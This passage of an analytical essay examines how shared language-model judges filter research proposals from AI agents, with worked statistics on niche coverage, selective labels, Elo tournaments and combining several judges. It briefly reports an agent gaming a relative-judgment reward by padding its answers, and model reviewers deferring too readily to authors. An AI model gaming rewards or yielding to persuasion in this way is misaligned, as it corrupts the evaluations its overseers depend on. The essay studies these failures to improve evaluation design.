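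A penalty of one standard deviation has such a large effect because the threshold is far out in the tail of the distribution. The penalty makes a proposal seven times less likely to pass at a threshold of 1 and seventeen times less likely at a threshold of 2, so a strict filter is much more sensitive to a judge's biases than a lenient one.

### Whether more agents would refill the niches

In this model, adding agents leaves few niches empty if their proposals are independent. With ten times as many agents, each niche receives 100 proposals, an unfamiliar niche has a 0.90 probability of keeping at least one, and expected coverage rises to 9.5. The familiar niches still supply 87% of the surviving proposals.

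A fixed budget reverses this. The original filter passed about nine proposals. If the laboratory can still pay for only nine experiments, the threshold has to rise to about 2.1 to select nine from 1,000. An unfamiliar proposal then needs a true promise of 3.1. Expected coverage falls to 4.6, which is lower than with a tenth as many agents, and 95% of the proposals that pass come from familiar niches.

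New agents may also repeat what the old ones proposed. Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, had groups of AI agents discuss a topic and write a research proposal together, 50 times for each of 20 topics. The Vendi score of the proposals divided by the number of agents in a group fell from 1.03 for groups of three to 0.47 for groups of seven, so the Vendi score itself rose only from about 3.1 to 3.3. This may be partly because the agents talked to each other before writing.

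In *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) avoided that complication by asking models separately for hypotheses that would extend a published paper. For materials science papers, ten hypotheses from one model amounted to 2.9 distinct ones, and ten hypotheses from ten different models amounted to 3.6. For biology papers, the figures were 2.6 and 3.1. Bisht and colleagues add that critic agents can't make up for this lack of diversity, because they only reorder ideas a model has already produced.

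### Random error in the scores

A judge may have seen fewer examples of unfamiliar research and so score it more erratically. Suppose the random error has a standard deviation of 1 in the five unfamiliar niches and is still zero in the familiar ones. The pass rate in the unfamiliar niches rises from 2.3% to 7.9%, and expected coverage rises from 5.1 to 6.9. But some of the additional proposals pass only because of random error, and the average true promise of the unfamiliar proposals that pass drops from 2.37 to 1.32.

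Without any penalty, this much error would let through 24% of the unfamiliar proposals, more than the 15.9% that pass in the familiar niches. Emelianov, Gast and colleagues (2020) prove a general version of this result in *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance*. If two groups are equally good on average but one group's estimates are noisier, a selector who takes the highest estimates will favour the noisier group whenever fewer than half of the candidates are selected. So a shared judge with a global threshold can also let through too many unfamiliar proposals.

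Some penalty may be reasonable. An unfamiliar proposal whose promise looks like 2 scores exactly 1 after losing one point. If the judge's error varies as much as true promise does, half of the apparent promise is luck on average, so the expected true promise is 1. A familiar proposal that only just passes also has a true promise of 1. In this case the penalty correctly allows for the judge's uncertainty, at least if the aim is a high average. If only the best result counts, there is more reason to take a chance on the uncertain proposal.

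### Evidence that judges penalise the unfamiliar

Several studies suggest that model judges have a typicality bias. In the simulated conferences of *LLM-REVal* (2025), language model reviewers gave papers by a model-based research agent significantly higher scores than human papers on the same topics. Human reviewers didn't share that preference, and they saw value in human papers that the models kept scoring low. In *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, model judges favoured research questions written by models, but experts often called these questions narrow. Many seemed to be small changes to an idea in the background paper.

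*When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) compared human reviews of 1,441 machine-learning papers with reviews by GPT-5-mini. The humans gave more weight to novelty and clarity, while the model gave more to empirical rigour and implementation. A judge that filtered proposals with the model's priorities would probably give lower scores to proposals in a niche of speculative theory. However, the model was too generous to weak papers, and that leniency would help unfamiliar niches if their proposals were weak.

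Other results point the opposite way. *HindSight* (2026) checked model-written ideas against research published later and found that the ideas judges considered most novel tended to do worse. The judges rewarded ambitious framing, so the penalty $b_c$ might be negative for grand, loosely specified proposals. However, the comparison is biased because an idea gets credit for resembling published work. *HindSight* acknowledges that this could undervalue revolutionary ideas.

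The most direct test of typicality used short stories instead of research. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, followed two families of small open models through their training. They measured how predictable each story was to a language model and asked the models at every stage which of two stories was better. Training made the models' own writing more predictable but barely changed how they judged stories. Their estimated preference for the more predictable story never grew by as much as one percentage point, although the data could not exclude growth of about five points for the pairs that differed most. The wording of the question had a larger effect. When asked which text was "more creative", one judge preferred a word-scrambled version of a story to the original 87% of the time.

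Nik Khah and Bahreini then tried to produce pairs of stories that were equally good but differed in predictability, but couldn't do so reliably. Of the eight less predictable stories that they rated blind, three scored 2 or less out of 5 for coherence, compared with one of the eight more predictable ones. In one of the weak stories, a river on a map turned out not to have existed for centuries. A judge would be right to give such stories low scores, so a study can't treat low scores for unusual proposals as proof of bias without checking whether the proposals were good.

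The effect of a penalty also depends on the spread of the scores. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) used 25,139 expert ratings of research ideas to test three model judges. None correlated above 0.35 with the experts on any criterion, and their ratings bunched in the upper middle of the scale. Bunching makes small biases important. If a judge's scores on a ten-point scale have a standard deviation of half a point, a half-point deduction does as much damage as the penalty of 1 in the ten-niche example.

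### Where a judge acts without a threshold

Removing the global threshold restores the ten niches in the example, but the judge still influences an archive in at least four other ways.

The shared judge chooses the winner within each niche. Suppose two proposals fall in the niche for proofs about training data. One extends a known bound and has a true promise of 6, and the other borrows a technique from a distant branch of mathematics and has a true promise of 8. If the judge takes 3 points off the second for being unusual, the first wins by 6 to 5. The penalty changes the result because it applies to only one of the two proposals, whereas an equal penalty on both would cancel out. When the same thing happens in every niche, the archive has full coverage but contains only the most conventional member of each niche.

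The judge may also decide which niche a proposal belongs to, as the language model does in *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback*. In the opening example of twelve proposals from four agents, the cell for proofs about training procedures was empty, so any proposal placed there would survive in an archive with local competition. But a proposal might prove a property of a training procedure and illustrate it with a small experiment. If the judge files it under experiments on training, it has to beat the best of the three proposals already there, which scored 8. *Evolve to Inspire* (2025) used GPT-4o-mini and another model to rate images and place them on a grid, and found their ratings of both quality and kind too crude and inconsistent to guide the search.

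Novelty judgments can go wrong in a similar way. In a pilot study for *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), a model judge treated a citation as a sign that the work lacked originality, and letting the judge search the literature didn't solve the problem. If two agents proposed the same new idea and only one cited the closest earlier work, an archive that admits proposals by their novelty might accept only the proposal without the citation.

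The judge's scores can also affect which proposals become parents of new ones. MAP-Elites picks parents at random, but some systems favour high scorers. In the separate example of the six proposals A to F, A, D and F won their cells with scores of 9, 5 and 3. If the chance of becoming a parent is proportional to the score, they get 53%, 29% and 18% of the offspring. If D and F each lose two points for being unfamiliar, the shares become 69%, 23% and 8%. All three are still in the archive, but F now gets 8 out of 100 attempts at improvement, compared with 33 under random choice.

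Finally, the laboratory has to choose which archived proposals to test. If it can run one experiment a week and always picks the highest-scoring untested proposal, it tests A first. If the search then replaces A with a proposal that scores 9.2, and later with one that scores 9.4, every experiment goes to the same cell. Coverage is 3/4 in the archive but 1/4 among the experiments. Testing proposals in order of score until the money runs out is in effect a global threshold applied at a later stage.

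Bisht and colleagues worry about this in the search for solid materials that conduct lithium ions in batteries. Two families of compounds, LLZO and NASICON, dominate the literature. If laboratories ask several models what to synthesise and all suggest those families, less familiar chemistries will get little laboratory time. This is a concern rather than a measurement of how laboratories spend their time.

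### Why the loss can go unnoticed

In the ten-niche example, the penalty raises the survivors' mean true promise from 1.53 to 1.63, because the few unfamiliar proposals that pass have to be exceptionally good. It also cuts the number of survivors from about 16 to 9. A team that tracked only the average result of its experiments would conclude that the filter had improved.

Nobody tests the rejected proposals, so the information that could correct this impression is missing. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. A bank must make a loan to learn whether the borrower will repay it, and *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives bail, hiring and school admissions as further examples. It constructs a simple case in which a deployed model accepts only one type of applicant, all of whom succeed. The records then contain only successes and no information about the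 other type.

*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) examines the case where human decision-makers all reject the same group. An algorithm with no outcome data for that group can't learn about it without further assumptions. It can only extrapolate from other groups, possibly wrongly. When decision-makers disagree, one sometimes accepts a case that another would have rejected, and the outcome becomes known. A shared judge removes this source of evidence, and using several judges may do little to restore it if they judge in much the same way.

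Retraining the judge on results may not help. *The Effect of the Rooney Rule on Implicit Bias* (2020) models a hiring panel that adjusts its bias after seeing how well the people it selected perform. If the panel selects nobody from a group, it has no results from that group to learn from. A judge trained on records of executed proposals, like the one in *HARPA*, has the same problem if an earlier filter decided which proposals to execute.

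*Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2024), for example, used job application records from a large American company to compare two algorithms for choosing whom to interview. Both predicted each applicant's chance of being hired and updated their predictions with the outcomes of the applicants they chose. The first picked the applicants with the highest predicted chance. Black and Hispanic applicants made up 4.2% of its picks, compared with 9.4% of the people the company actually interviewed. When two applicants had equal predictions, the second algorithm ranked the one with the less certain prediction higher, and Black and Hispanic applicants made up 24.3% of its picks.

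The study estimates, by one method, that the company would have hired 32% of the first algorithm's picks and 27% of the second's, compared with 10% of its recruiters' picks. Both algorithms were therefore much better than the recruiters at finding people the company would hire, but the first narrowed the pool even though it updated on its own choices. The study mainly measured quality by whether the company hired someone, which is a weaker test than how well that person did the job.

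*Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) shows mathematically that, for a decision-maker who wants the highest average reward over an unlimited period, the best policy always leaves some chance of acceptance, however bad the record so far. A fixed threshold gives no such chance to a niche whose proposals all score below it.

### Telling an underrated niche from a bad one

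Those who trust the filter reply that a niche may be empty because its proposals were bad. The judge's scores can't show whether this is the reason. Three niches illustrate the problem at a threshold of 1, again without random error. The first is familiar, the second is equally good but has a penalty of 1, and the third has no penalty but its proposals are one point worse on average.

| | Familiar niche | Underrated niche | Bad niche |
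|---|---|---|---|
| Average true promise | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Penalty | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Pass rate | 15.9% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| Average score of survivors | 1.53 | 1.37 | 1.37 |
| Average true promise of survivors | 1.53 | 2.37 | 1.37 |
| Average true promise of rejected proposals | −0.29 | −0.06 | −1.06 |

The underrated niche and the bad niche have exactly the same distribution of scores, so no analysis of scores could distinguish them. The difference appears only when someone carries out the projects. Survivors from the underrated niche do much better than familiar survivors, while survivors from the bad niche do slightly worse.

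Research on discrimination uses the same comparison. A benchmark test compares how often members of each group are accepted, and an outcome test compares how well the accepted members do afterwards. Either can mislead, because a lower acceptance rate may reflect a real difference in quality, and average outcomes depend on everyone accepted, not just those near the threshold. Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, examined 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina and found that the outcome test could mislead in practice.

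Gaebler and Goel (2024), in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, prove that the two tests together are reliable if a group's share of the candidates steadily rises or steadily falls as the chance of success increases. Under that condition, a group with both a lower acceptance rate and better outcomes must have faced a higher bar. The underrated niche in the table meets both tests, while the bad niche has only the lower acceptance rate.

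The condition can fail when one group varies more than the other. Gaebler and Goel give an example in which a bank applies the same standard to everyone, but one group gets loans less often (38% against 50%) and repays them more often (67% against 62%). Its members are more often either very safe or very risky. Unfamiliar research could well be like this, with many hopeless projects and a few excellent ones. In the ten-niche model, if a niche had an average promise of −2 and twice the usual spread, 6.7% of its proposals would pass, and those would have an average promise of 1.88. The niche would look underrated even though the judge had treated it fairly. Gaebler and Goel found that the condition held approximately in data on lending, law school, bail and police searches, but this is weak evidence about research proposals.

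A negative result proves less than a positive one. *Bias at the Borderline* (2026), which applies the combined test to borderline decisions in peer review, stresses that failing to find a higher bar isn't evidence that the bar was equal. Sample size is one reason for caution. At a pass rate of 2.3%, it takes about 1,300 proposals from underrated niches to get 30 survivors whose results can be compared, and an empty niche supplies none.

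Carrying out a random sample of rejected proposals would give the most informative data. Most would fail, so it is more efficient to concentrate on those just below the threshold. In the underrated niche, such a proposal has a true promise of almost 2, compared with almost 1 in the familiar and bad niches. The results would have to come from the experiments themselves, because a judge that penalised the proposal could also penalise the final report.

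Random differences between judges can serve the same purpose. Li and colleagues studied a company that assigned applicants to screeners at random. Some screeners were more lenient than others, and the additional applicants they let through showed how borderline applicants turned out. A system with a single shared judge would have to create that variation itself, for example by lowering the threshold for randomly chosen proposals in every niche.

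## The view that one accurate judge is better than several

A biased shared judge does so much damage because its errors reach every agent. The case for a common standard begins with the fact that corrections to a shared judge also reach every agent. An accurate judge would have no typicality bias to spread. In the ten-niche model, removing the penalty on unfamiliar proposals raises expected coverage from 5.1 to 8.2 niches, even though all agents still share one judge and one threshold.

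A laboratory also tests better projects when its judge is more accurate. Suppose it tests the best-scoring tenth of a large pool, and both promise and scores follow a normal distribution. If the scores have a correlation of $r$ with true promise, the chosen proposals are on average about $1.75r$ standard deviations more promising than the pool. The gain is 0.61 standard deviations for a judge with $r = 0.35$ and 1.05 for one with $r = 0.6$.

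Adding a weaker judge can undo some of this gain. If one judge's scores have a correlation of 0.6 with true promise, another's have a correlation of 0.2, and their errors are independent, the plain average of their scores has a correlation of only 0.53. Two equally good judges with independent errors would do better together than alone. Giving different proposals to different judges would also make a proposal's outcome depend on how strict its judge happened to be.

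A single judge also needs only 1,000 calls to score 1,000 proposals, and it needn't be very accurate to remove the weakest. If its scores had a correlation of 0.5 with proposal quality and it dropped the lower half of the pool, it would lose a proposal 2.33 standard deviations above average about 9% of the time.

But a judge can be accurate overall and still have a serious typicality bias. In the ten-niche model, the scores with the penalty correlate at 0.89 with true promise, which would be exceptionally high for a real judge, but the penalty still empties most of the unfamiliar niches. A single correlation therefore can't show that a judge is safe to share. That requires comparing the judge's errors in familiar and unfamiliar niches.

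### Ranking instead of marking

A judge can also put proposals on a common scale by comparing them. Google's AI co-scientist, a group of cooperating agents that write and revise research hypotheses, does this with a tournament. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues described the system in *Towards an AI co-scientist* (2025), and *Nature* published their article *Accelerating scientific discovery with co-scientist* in 2026.

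In the 2025 version, each new hypothesis gets an Elo rating of 1200. Elo ratings come from chess. If hypothesis $i$ meets hypothesis $j$, the formula first gives its expected result from the two ratings and then adjusts its rating:

$$E_i = \frac{1}{1+10^{(R_j-R_i)/400}}, \qquad R_i \leftarrow R_i + K(S_i - E_i)$$

where $S_i$ is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and $K$ sets the size of the adjustment. With $K = 32$, a newcomer that beats another newcomer rises to 1216 and the loser falls to 1184. A newcomer that beats a hypothesis rated 1400 gains 24 points, because the formula gave it only a 24% chance.

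The judge compares the leading hypotheses through a simulated debate of several turns and the others in a single turn. Another agent measures how similar the hypotheses are, and the tournament favours matches between similar ones. This resembles local competition, but the ratings are global. Every point one hypothesis gains, another loses, so if all matches took place within niches, each niche would keep an average of 1200 however harsh the judge was. Matches between niches are needed to make the ratings comparable, but they also allow a bias towards typical hypotheses to affect the ratings. If the judge chooses the familiar one of two equally good hypotheses 64% of the time, their ratings will settle about 100 points apart.

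Gottweis and colleagues tested the ratings on difficult science questions with known answers and found that higher-rated answers were more often correct. This is encouraging, but recognising a promising project is a different task from choosing a correct answer.

Lin, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *SciDER*, describe a research system that ranks whole batches of ideas. They consider the absolute scores of language models so noisy and badly calibrated that using them to choose from a small pool is "effectively random". Their system starts with eight ideas and asks the judge to put them in order, without ties, for novelty, feasibility, impact and specificity. With $n$ ideas, each rank becomes a score of

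$$\frac{n+1-\text{rank}}{n},$$

and the system adds the four scores with weights of 0.30, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.20. An idea that is fourth on everything gets 0.625. One that is first for novelty, last for feasibility, third for impact and seventh for specificity gets 0.569, so the middling idea comes out ahead.

The system then keeps the four highest-ranked ideas (top-k retention with $k = 4$) and protects the best of the original ideas from removal. It uses the survivors to write three improved ideas and one that combines two of them, then ranks everything again. By default it does this three times, within a limit of 60 calls to the model.

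Ranking removes the noise from a judge being uniformly harsher on some days than others, because taking a point off every idea leaves the order the same. But a deduction for only one kind of idea changes the order. Top-k retention also applies a single cutoff to the whole pool, which moves with the scores in it. All four survivors can therefore be of the same kind, and the next ideas are generated from them.

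On a benchmark of AI research ideas, the search raised Lin and colleagues' novelty score from 45.79 to 56.67 and their quality score from 3.64 to 4.06. The scores compare ideas before and after the whole search, including the rewriting, so they don't show how much the ranking contributed or whether the ideas became more alike.

Relative judgments can also go wrong when a system is trained on them. *IdeaScientist* tried rewarding one of its agents whenever a model judge rated parts of the agent's idea above the matching parts of a human paper. The agent's answers became longer and more elaborate, and the reward rose sharply to about 0.83 and then repeatedly collapsed. With an absolute rubric, the reward stayed near 0.66, so *IdeaScientist* kept the rubric.

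### How accurate the judges are

In *IdeaScientist*, from October 2026, the three best model judges seemed to match human scoring about as well as a second expert did. Their correlations with human scores were 0.51 to 0.59, and the correlation between two experts was 0.56. This comparison slightly favors the models, because their scores were compared with the average of two experts, which is less noisy than either expert alone. A third expert who agreed with each of the others at 0.56 would have a correlation of about 0.63 with their average. The sample was also only 50 proposals, so a correlation of 0.55 on one criterion has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.32 to 0.72.

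A much larger study found much weaker agreement. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, analyse the same 25,139 ratings as *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*. They extracted the puzzles behind preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, and had 26 language models propose hypotheses to solve them. They then sent each preprint author five hypotheses about their own puzzle. Of the 6,749 scientists who took part, 5,259 gave usable ratings, from 1 to 9, for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and willingness to adopt the idea.

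The three prompted judges were Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek R1 and a version of OpenAI's o4-mini that searches the web. They used the same rubric as the scientists. The o4-mini judge did best, but none of its correlations exceeded 0.35. Telling the judges to use the extremes of the scale raised the standard deviation of their bunched scores by only 0.33 points.

Bao and colleagues also tested the judges on pairs of hypotheses that the same scientist had rated differently. Preferences derived from the judges' separate scores matched the scientist's in only 30% to 55% of pairs, depending on the judge and dimension. Agreement could fall below 50% because the judges often gave both hypotheses nearly the same score. When asked directly which hypothesis was better, the judges matched the scientist in 53% to 61% of pairs. This supports the argument for comparisons over scores, but swapping the order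 of the hypotheses or asking which was worse changed the judges' answers considerably.

Several differences between the two studies could explain the gap:

- **Raters.** Each hypothesis in the larger study had one rating instead of an average of two. This explains only part of the gap, since the best judges in *IdeaScientist* would still have had correlations of about 0.45 to 0.52 with a single expert. Thousands of scientists also use a scale in different ways, and a judge can't know which of them are generous. The authors also knew how their own studies had turned out, although the judges did best on probability of truth, where that knowledge should matter most.
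- **Fields.** The 50 proposals were all in machine learning, and the larger study had none from arXiv, where most machine-learning preprints appear.
- **Proposals.** The 50 proposals were detailed plans from nine systems of varying quality. The hypotheses were typically one to three sentences long, and each scientist's five all addressed one puzzle, so there was less to read and probably less difference in quality.
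- **Dimensions.** The *IdeaScientist* comparison included clarity and relevance, which a reader can largely assess from the text. The probability that a hypothesis is true is harder to see on the page.
- **Models.** Most of the judges in *IdeaScientist* date from 2026, while those in the larger study date from 2025.

Neither study ran its judges on the other's proposals, so nobody knows how much each difference matters. Both also measure how well judges agree with experts, not how well they predict which projects would succeed.

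### A judge trained on scientists' ratings

Bao and colleagues then trained a judge of their own. They began with Qwen3-14B, a small open model, and turned the ratings into pairs in which a scientist had rated one hypothesis above another. The model gives each hypothesis $y$ a score $r_d(y)$ on dimension $d$ (novelty, feasibility or probability), and training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{d} \alpha_d \log \sigma\Big(s_d\big[r_d(y_a)-r_d(y_b)\big]-\lambda m_d\Big).$$

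Here $s_d$ is 1 if the scientist rated $y_a$ higher and $-1$ if the scientist rated $y_b$ higher, $m_d$ is the gap between the ratings, and $\alpha_d$ is the weight of the dimension. The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. Without the term $\lambda m_d$, this is the Bradley–Terry model. The additional term raises the target difference in scores when the scientist saw a bigger difference in quality.

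For example, suppose a scientist rates two hypotheses 8 and 5 for novelty, and the model scores the first 3 points above the second. The loss is only 0.05 if $\lambda = 0$, but 0.69 if $\lambda = 1$. The ordinary model has a loss of 0.69 when it scores both hypotheses equally, so with $\lambda = 1$ training continues to push the scores apart.

The researchers used only four pairs for each scientist, each linking one hypothesis to the next. When they added pairs whose order could be inferred from these four, the model got about 90% of the training pairs right but fewer than 60% of new ones. The prompt also included the scientist's own hypotheses to represent their point of view.

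They trained one general model on all the fields and a specialised model for each field. The table gives the percentage of new pairs that each model put in the same order as the scientist, with the general model listed first.

| Field | Novelty | Feasibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 63.1 / 68.6 | 56.7 / 62.1 | 64.2 / 67.2 |
| Chemistry | 62.8 / 60.0 | 59.1 / 47.6 | 67.7 / 62.0 |
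| Medicine | 62.2 / 66.5 | 66.0 / 59.6 | 68.5 / 65.5 |
| Social science | 62.8 / 64.3 | 62.2 / 62.2 | 63.6 / 66.8 |

Specialised models were better than the general one in biology and social science, but in chemistry, which supplied only 3% of the preprints, the specialised model was worse on every dimension. The strongest ready-made reward model tested scored 49% for novelty, 53% for feasibility and 55% for probability, so training on scientists' ratings clearly helped.

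Bao and colleagues compare these results with human agreement of 61%, which they calculated from reviews of 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences. This figure is how often a second reviewer agreed when one reviewer scored one paper above another. When only the better of the two models in each cell is counted, the trained judge beats 61% in every cell except feasibility in chemistry. Five of the 24 individual results fall below 61%.

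The benchmark is a modest one. If two sets of scores follow a joint normal distribution with correlation $r$, they put a random pair in the same order with probability

$$\frac{1}{2}+\frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}.$$

By this formula, 61% agreement corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.34, while the correlation of 0.56 between the two experts in *IdeaScientist* corresponds to 69% agreement. The best result after training, 68.6% for novelty in biology, is close to that 69%. But the conference reviewers were assessing finished papers, many of them in computer science. No second scientist rated the hypotheses in the survey, so it is unknown how well two biologists would agree on them.

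### What such a judge might learn

A judge that predicts scientists' ratings well will also reproduce their biases. Bao and colleagues found that scientists were more willing to adopt ideas that resembled their own, even after controlling for how they rated the ideas' quality. An increase of 0.1 in similarity, on a scale where 1 means identical in content, was associated with a rise of about 0.13 points in willingness to adopt.

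Scientists also cared more about whether an idea was likely to be true than whether it was new. When a scientist rated one idea a point higher than another for probability, their willingness to adopt it was 0.31 points higher. An extra point for feasibility added 0.13 and an extra point for novelty added 0.12, so an idea needed about 2.6 more points of novelty to make up for one less point of probability. Probability mattered more in biology and medicine than in social science. Bao and colleagues suggest this is because failed experiments cost more in the life sciences.

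The trained judge doesn't learn these preferences directly, because it was trained on the three quality ratings and not on willingness to adopt. This avoids at least one problem, since senior scientists were less willing to adopt the ideas but didn't rate their quality noticeably lower.

But resemblance also affected the quality ratings. An idea that was 0.1 closer to the scientist's own got about 0.34 points more for probability and 0.23 more for feasibility, but 0.32 less for novelty. A judge that copied this pattern and added the three scores would give the more familiar idea an advantage of about 0.26 points. To cancel that advantage, novelty would need about 1.8 times the weight of each of the other two scores.

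Some of this preference may come from knowledge, since a scientist who has already tested a hypothesis has good reason to think that similar ones are feasible and true. The ratings don't distinguish this from attachment to one's own ideas. If a laboratory put its own past hypotheses in a shared judge's prompt, as the training did with each scientist's, the judge might favour similar hypotheses from every agent.

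### Scoring novelty separately

Defenders of a single judge reply that it can score novelty separately, and the laboratory can decide how much that score counts. Bao and colleagues' trained models offer some support for this. A model trained only on novelty predicted novelty in 62% to 66% of pairs, depending on the field, but feasibility in only 41% to 49%, so it had learned something other than general quality. The separation isn't complete, though, because in biology a model trained only on probability also predicted novelty in 62% of pairs.

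*AGENTIDEABENCH* (Mo, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) goes further by changing the evidence behind the novelty score. The system searches for earlier work on the same subject before three model critics score a hypothesis. The critics must justify their novelty scores with the search results and may not overrule those results from memory. This addresses a common mistake, in which a judge rates an idea as new because the earlier work is missing from its memory.

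The overall score gives originality a weight of 2, impact 1.5, feasibility 1, and clarity and specificity 0.5 each. Suppose a bold proposal scores 9 for originality, 7 for impact, 3 for feasibility, and 6 each for clarity and specificity, while a safe one scores 4, 6, 9, 8 and 8. A plain average favours the safe proposal by 7.0 to 6.2, but with these weights the bold one wins by 6.8 to 6.2. The weights don't help if the system also sets a minimum for each criterion and rejects the bold proposal for its feasibility score of 3.

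The originality score behaved differently from the others. When models searched the literature themselves instead of using a fixed reading list, their hypotheses scored higher for feasibility, clarity and specificity, but not for originality. Mo and colleagues rewrote landmark papers in the benchmark's format, and these scored 1.00 to 2.24 points above the models' average for their discipline. This suggests that the critics give high scores to work that turned out to be important, though they may have recognised some of the ideas.

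A separate novelty score still depends on someone's idea of what is new. Bao and colleagues gave the scientist's hypotheses to their web-search judge as a point of view. The judge became less accurate on novelty when those hypotheses conflicted with the literature it found about what was new.

*IdeaScientist* averages three measures of novelty. Two compare a proposal with the closest earlier papers. The third gives a proposal full marks if it adapts a mechanism from a different problem setting and zero otherwise. The system is designed to find such mechanisms, and it scored 70.9 on this measure, against 15.2 for DeepScientist, the strongest competing system on the same underlying model. It led by about 10 points on the other two measures. If a laboratory used the third measure in a shared filter, a new idea that borrowed nothing would score zero on it, and every agent would have a reason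 to propose transfers between fields.

The model judge rated the trained version of the system 14 points ahead of DeepScientist overall. But when two human annotators compared proposals on 50 problems without knowing which system had written them, neither system won significantly more often.

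## The view that proposals should face different judges

Advocates of using different judges assume that every judge will underrate some kinds of research. They therefore try to use judges that underrate different kinds, rather than wait for one that underrates none.

### How judges can differ

The simplest way to vary the judges is to use different models. *LiveIdeaBench* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tests the scientific ideas of language models with a panel of ten strong models, at most two from any one organisation. Three judges picked at random score each idea, and no model scores its own. In a check on ideas about partial differential equations, the models' originality scores correlated at about 0.82 with those of human experts. This correlation is far higher than any that Bao and colleagues found, but it comes from one narrow field.

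One model can also act as several judges with different criteria. In *ReviewerToo*, Sahu, Larochelle and colleagues (2025) gave an open model, gpt-oss-120b, a range of reviewer personas. The theorist's prompt emphasised formal rigour and the empiricist's emphasised experiments, while other personas were simply harsh or permissive. On 1,963 submissions to ICLR 2025, the theorist's recommendations matched the conference's decision to accept or reject 71.9% of the time, compared with 53.6% for the harsh persona. Personas are easy to create, but they all depend on the same model's knowledge, so a gap in its training affects them all.

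Judges may also see different information. When Sahu and colleagues added a summary of related literature to the prompts, the empiricist's F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) rose from 64.8 to 70.7, but the score of a persona concerned with clear exposition fell from 70.5 to 68.2. Showing the personas a reply from a simulated author made all of them less accurate, mostly because they accepted more papers that the conference had rejected. Sahu and colleagues suspect that the model deferred too readily to authors. If so, showing every judge the same persuasive document could lead them all to make the same new error.

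Different agents or niches can have different judges. Research funders have tried something similar with distributed peer review, in which applicants review each other's proposals and each proposal gets its own set of reviewers. RoRI's *Democratising funding evaluation can slash the time it takes* describes a trial with the Volkswagen Foundation, which received about 140 proposals and compared this method with an ordinary panel. Distributed review cut the average reviewing time per person by around 60%. One worry is that a proposal's fate depends on who happens to read it. Stafford, in *Distributed Peer Review*, agrees that luck plays a large part but considers this true of research funding in general.

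### How to combine the scores

If several judges score the same proposal, the system needs a rule for turning their scores into one decision. With a fixed threshold, this rule can matter more than the number of judges.

The example with ten niches shows why. The set-up is the same as before, again without random error, except that each judge has a probability of one half of penalising any given niche by one point, independently of the other judges. A niche keeps at least one proposal with probability 0.822 without a penalty and 0.206 with one, so for a single judge expected coverage is

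$$10\left(\tfrac12\times 0.822+\tfrac12\times 0.206\right)\approx 5.1.$$

Averaging four judges' scores doesn't help, because it spreads the penalties more evenly but doesn't remove them. Typically two of the four penalise a niche, which leaves a penalty of half a point, and expected coverage is 5.0. With a hundred judges, nearly every niche would have a penalty close to half a point, and coverage would still be 5.0.

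If any one judge may admit a proposal, a niche suffers only when all four penalise it, which has a probability of 1/16. Expected coverage is then

$$10\left(\tfrac{15}{16}\times 0.822+\tfrac{1}{16}\times 0.206\right)\approx 7.8.$$

Two judges with this rule would already reach 6.7. Stricter voting rules do worse, and requiring all four judges to agree does worst.

| Rule | Expected coverage | Proposals that pass, out of 100 |
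|---|---|---|
| One judge for everything | 5.1 | 9 |
| One of four judges, drawn at random for each proposal | 5.9 | 9 |
| Average of four | 5.0 | 7 |
| Any one of four may admit | 7.8 | 15 |
| At least two of four must agree | 6.3 | 12 |
| At least three of four must agree | 4.0 | 7 |
| All four must agree | 2.4 | 3 |

Drawing a judge at random for each proposal raises coverage, because the ten proposals in a niche rarely all go to judges that penalise that niche. It needs no more model calls than a shared judge and passes the same number of proposals. Drawing one judge at random for each niche does not raise coverage, because all ten proposals in the niche still face the same judge. Assigning judges by niche would help only if each judge were a specialist that did not penalise its niche, in which case coverage would be 8.2.

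However, much of the advantage of letting any judge admit a proposal comes from leniency. If the laboratory can run only nine experiments and adjusts the threshold so that about nine proposals pass, expected coverage is 6.0 with this rule, 5.8 with averaging, and 5.1 with one judge. With the number of experiments fixed, having four judges helps, but the choice between these two rules makes little difference.

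Sahu and colleagues' results show how much the rule for combining recommendations can matter. The average of all their personas' recommendations matched the conference's decisions 64.8% of the time, worse than the theorist persona alone. A majority vote among the same personas reached 75.1%. A "metareviewer" reached 81.8%, close to the average human reviewer's 83.9%, but this was a model that did extra work, reading the reviews and the author's reply and throwing out claims that the paper didn't support. If the conference undervalued unusual papers, though, a panel could score highly by undervaluing them too.

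### The price of letting any judge admit

With random error, letting any judge admit a proposal also gives a mediocre proposal several chances to be lucky. Suppose the judges have no penalties but each score contains independent random error with a standard deviation of 1. A proposal of average promise, 0, passes one judge 16% of the time. The probability that it passes at least one of four is

$$1-(1-0.159)^4\approx 0.50.$$

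If the system averages the four judges' scores, an average proposal passes only 2% of the time. An excellent proposal, with a promise of 2, passes 84% of the time with one judge, 98% with the averaged score, and almost always if any one of the four judges can admit it. So averaging rejects very few excellent proposals and many more average ones.

In a pool of 100 proposals, about 24 would pass a single judge, with an average promise of 0.92. On the four judges' averaged score, 19 would pass, with an average promise of 1.29. About 51 would pass at least one of the four, with an average promise of 0.65, so a laboratory with money for only a few experiments would have to choose again among them.

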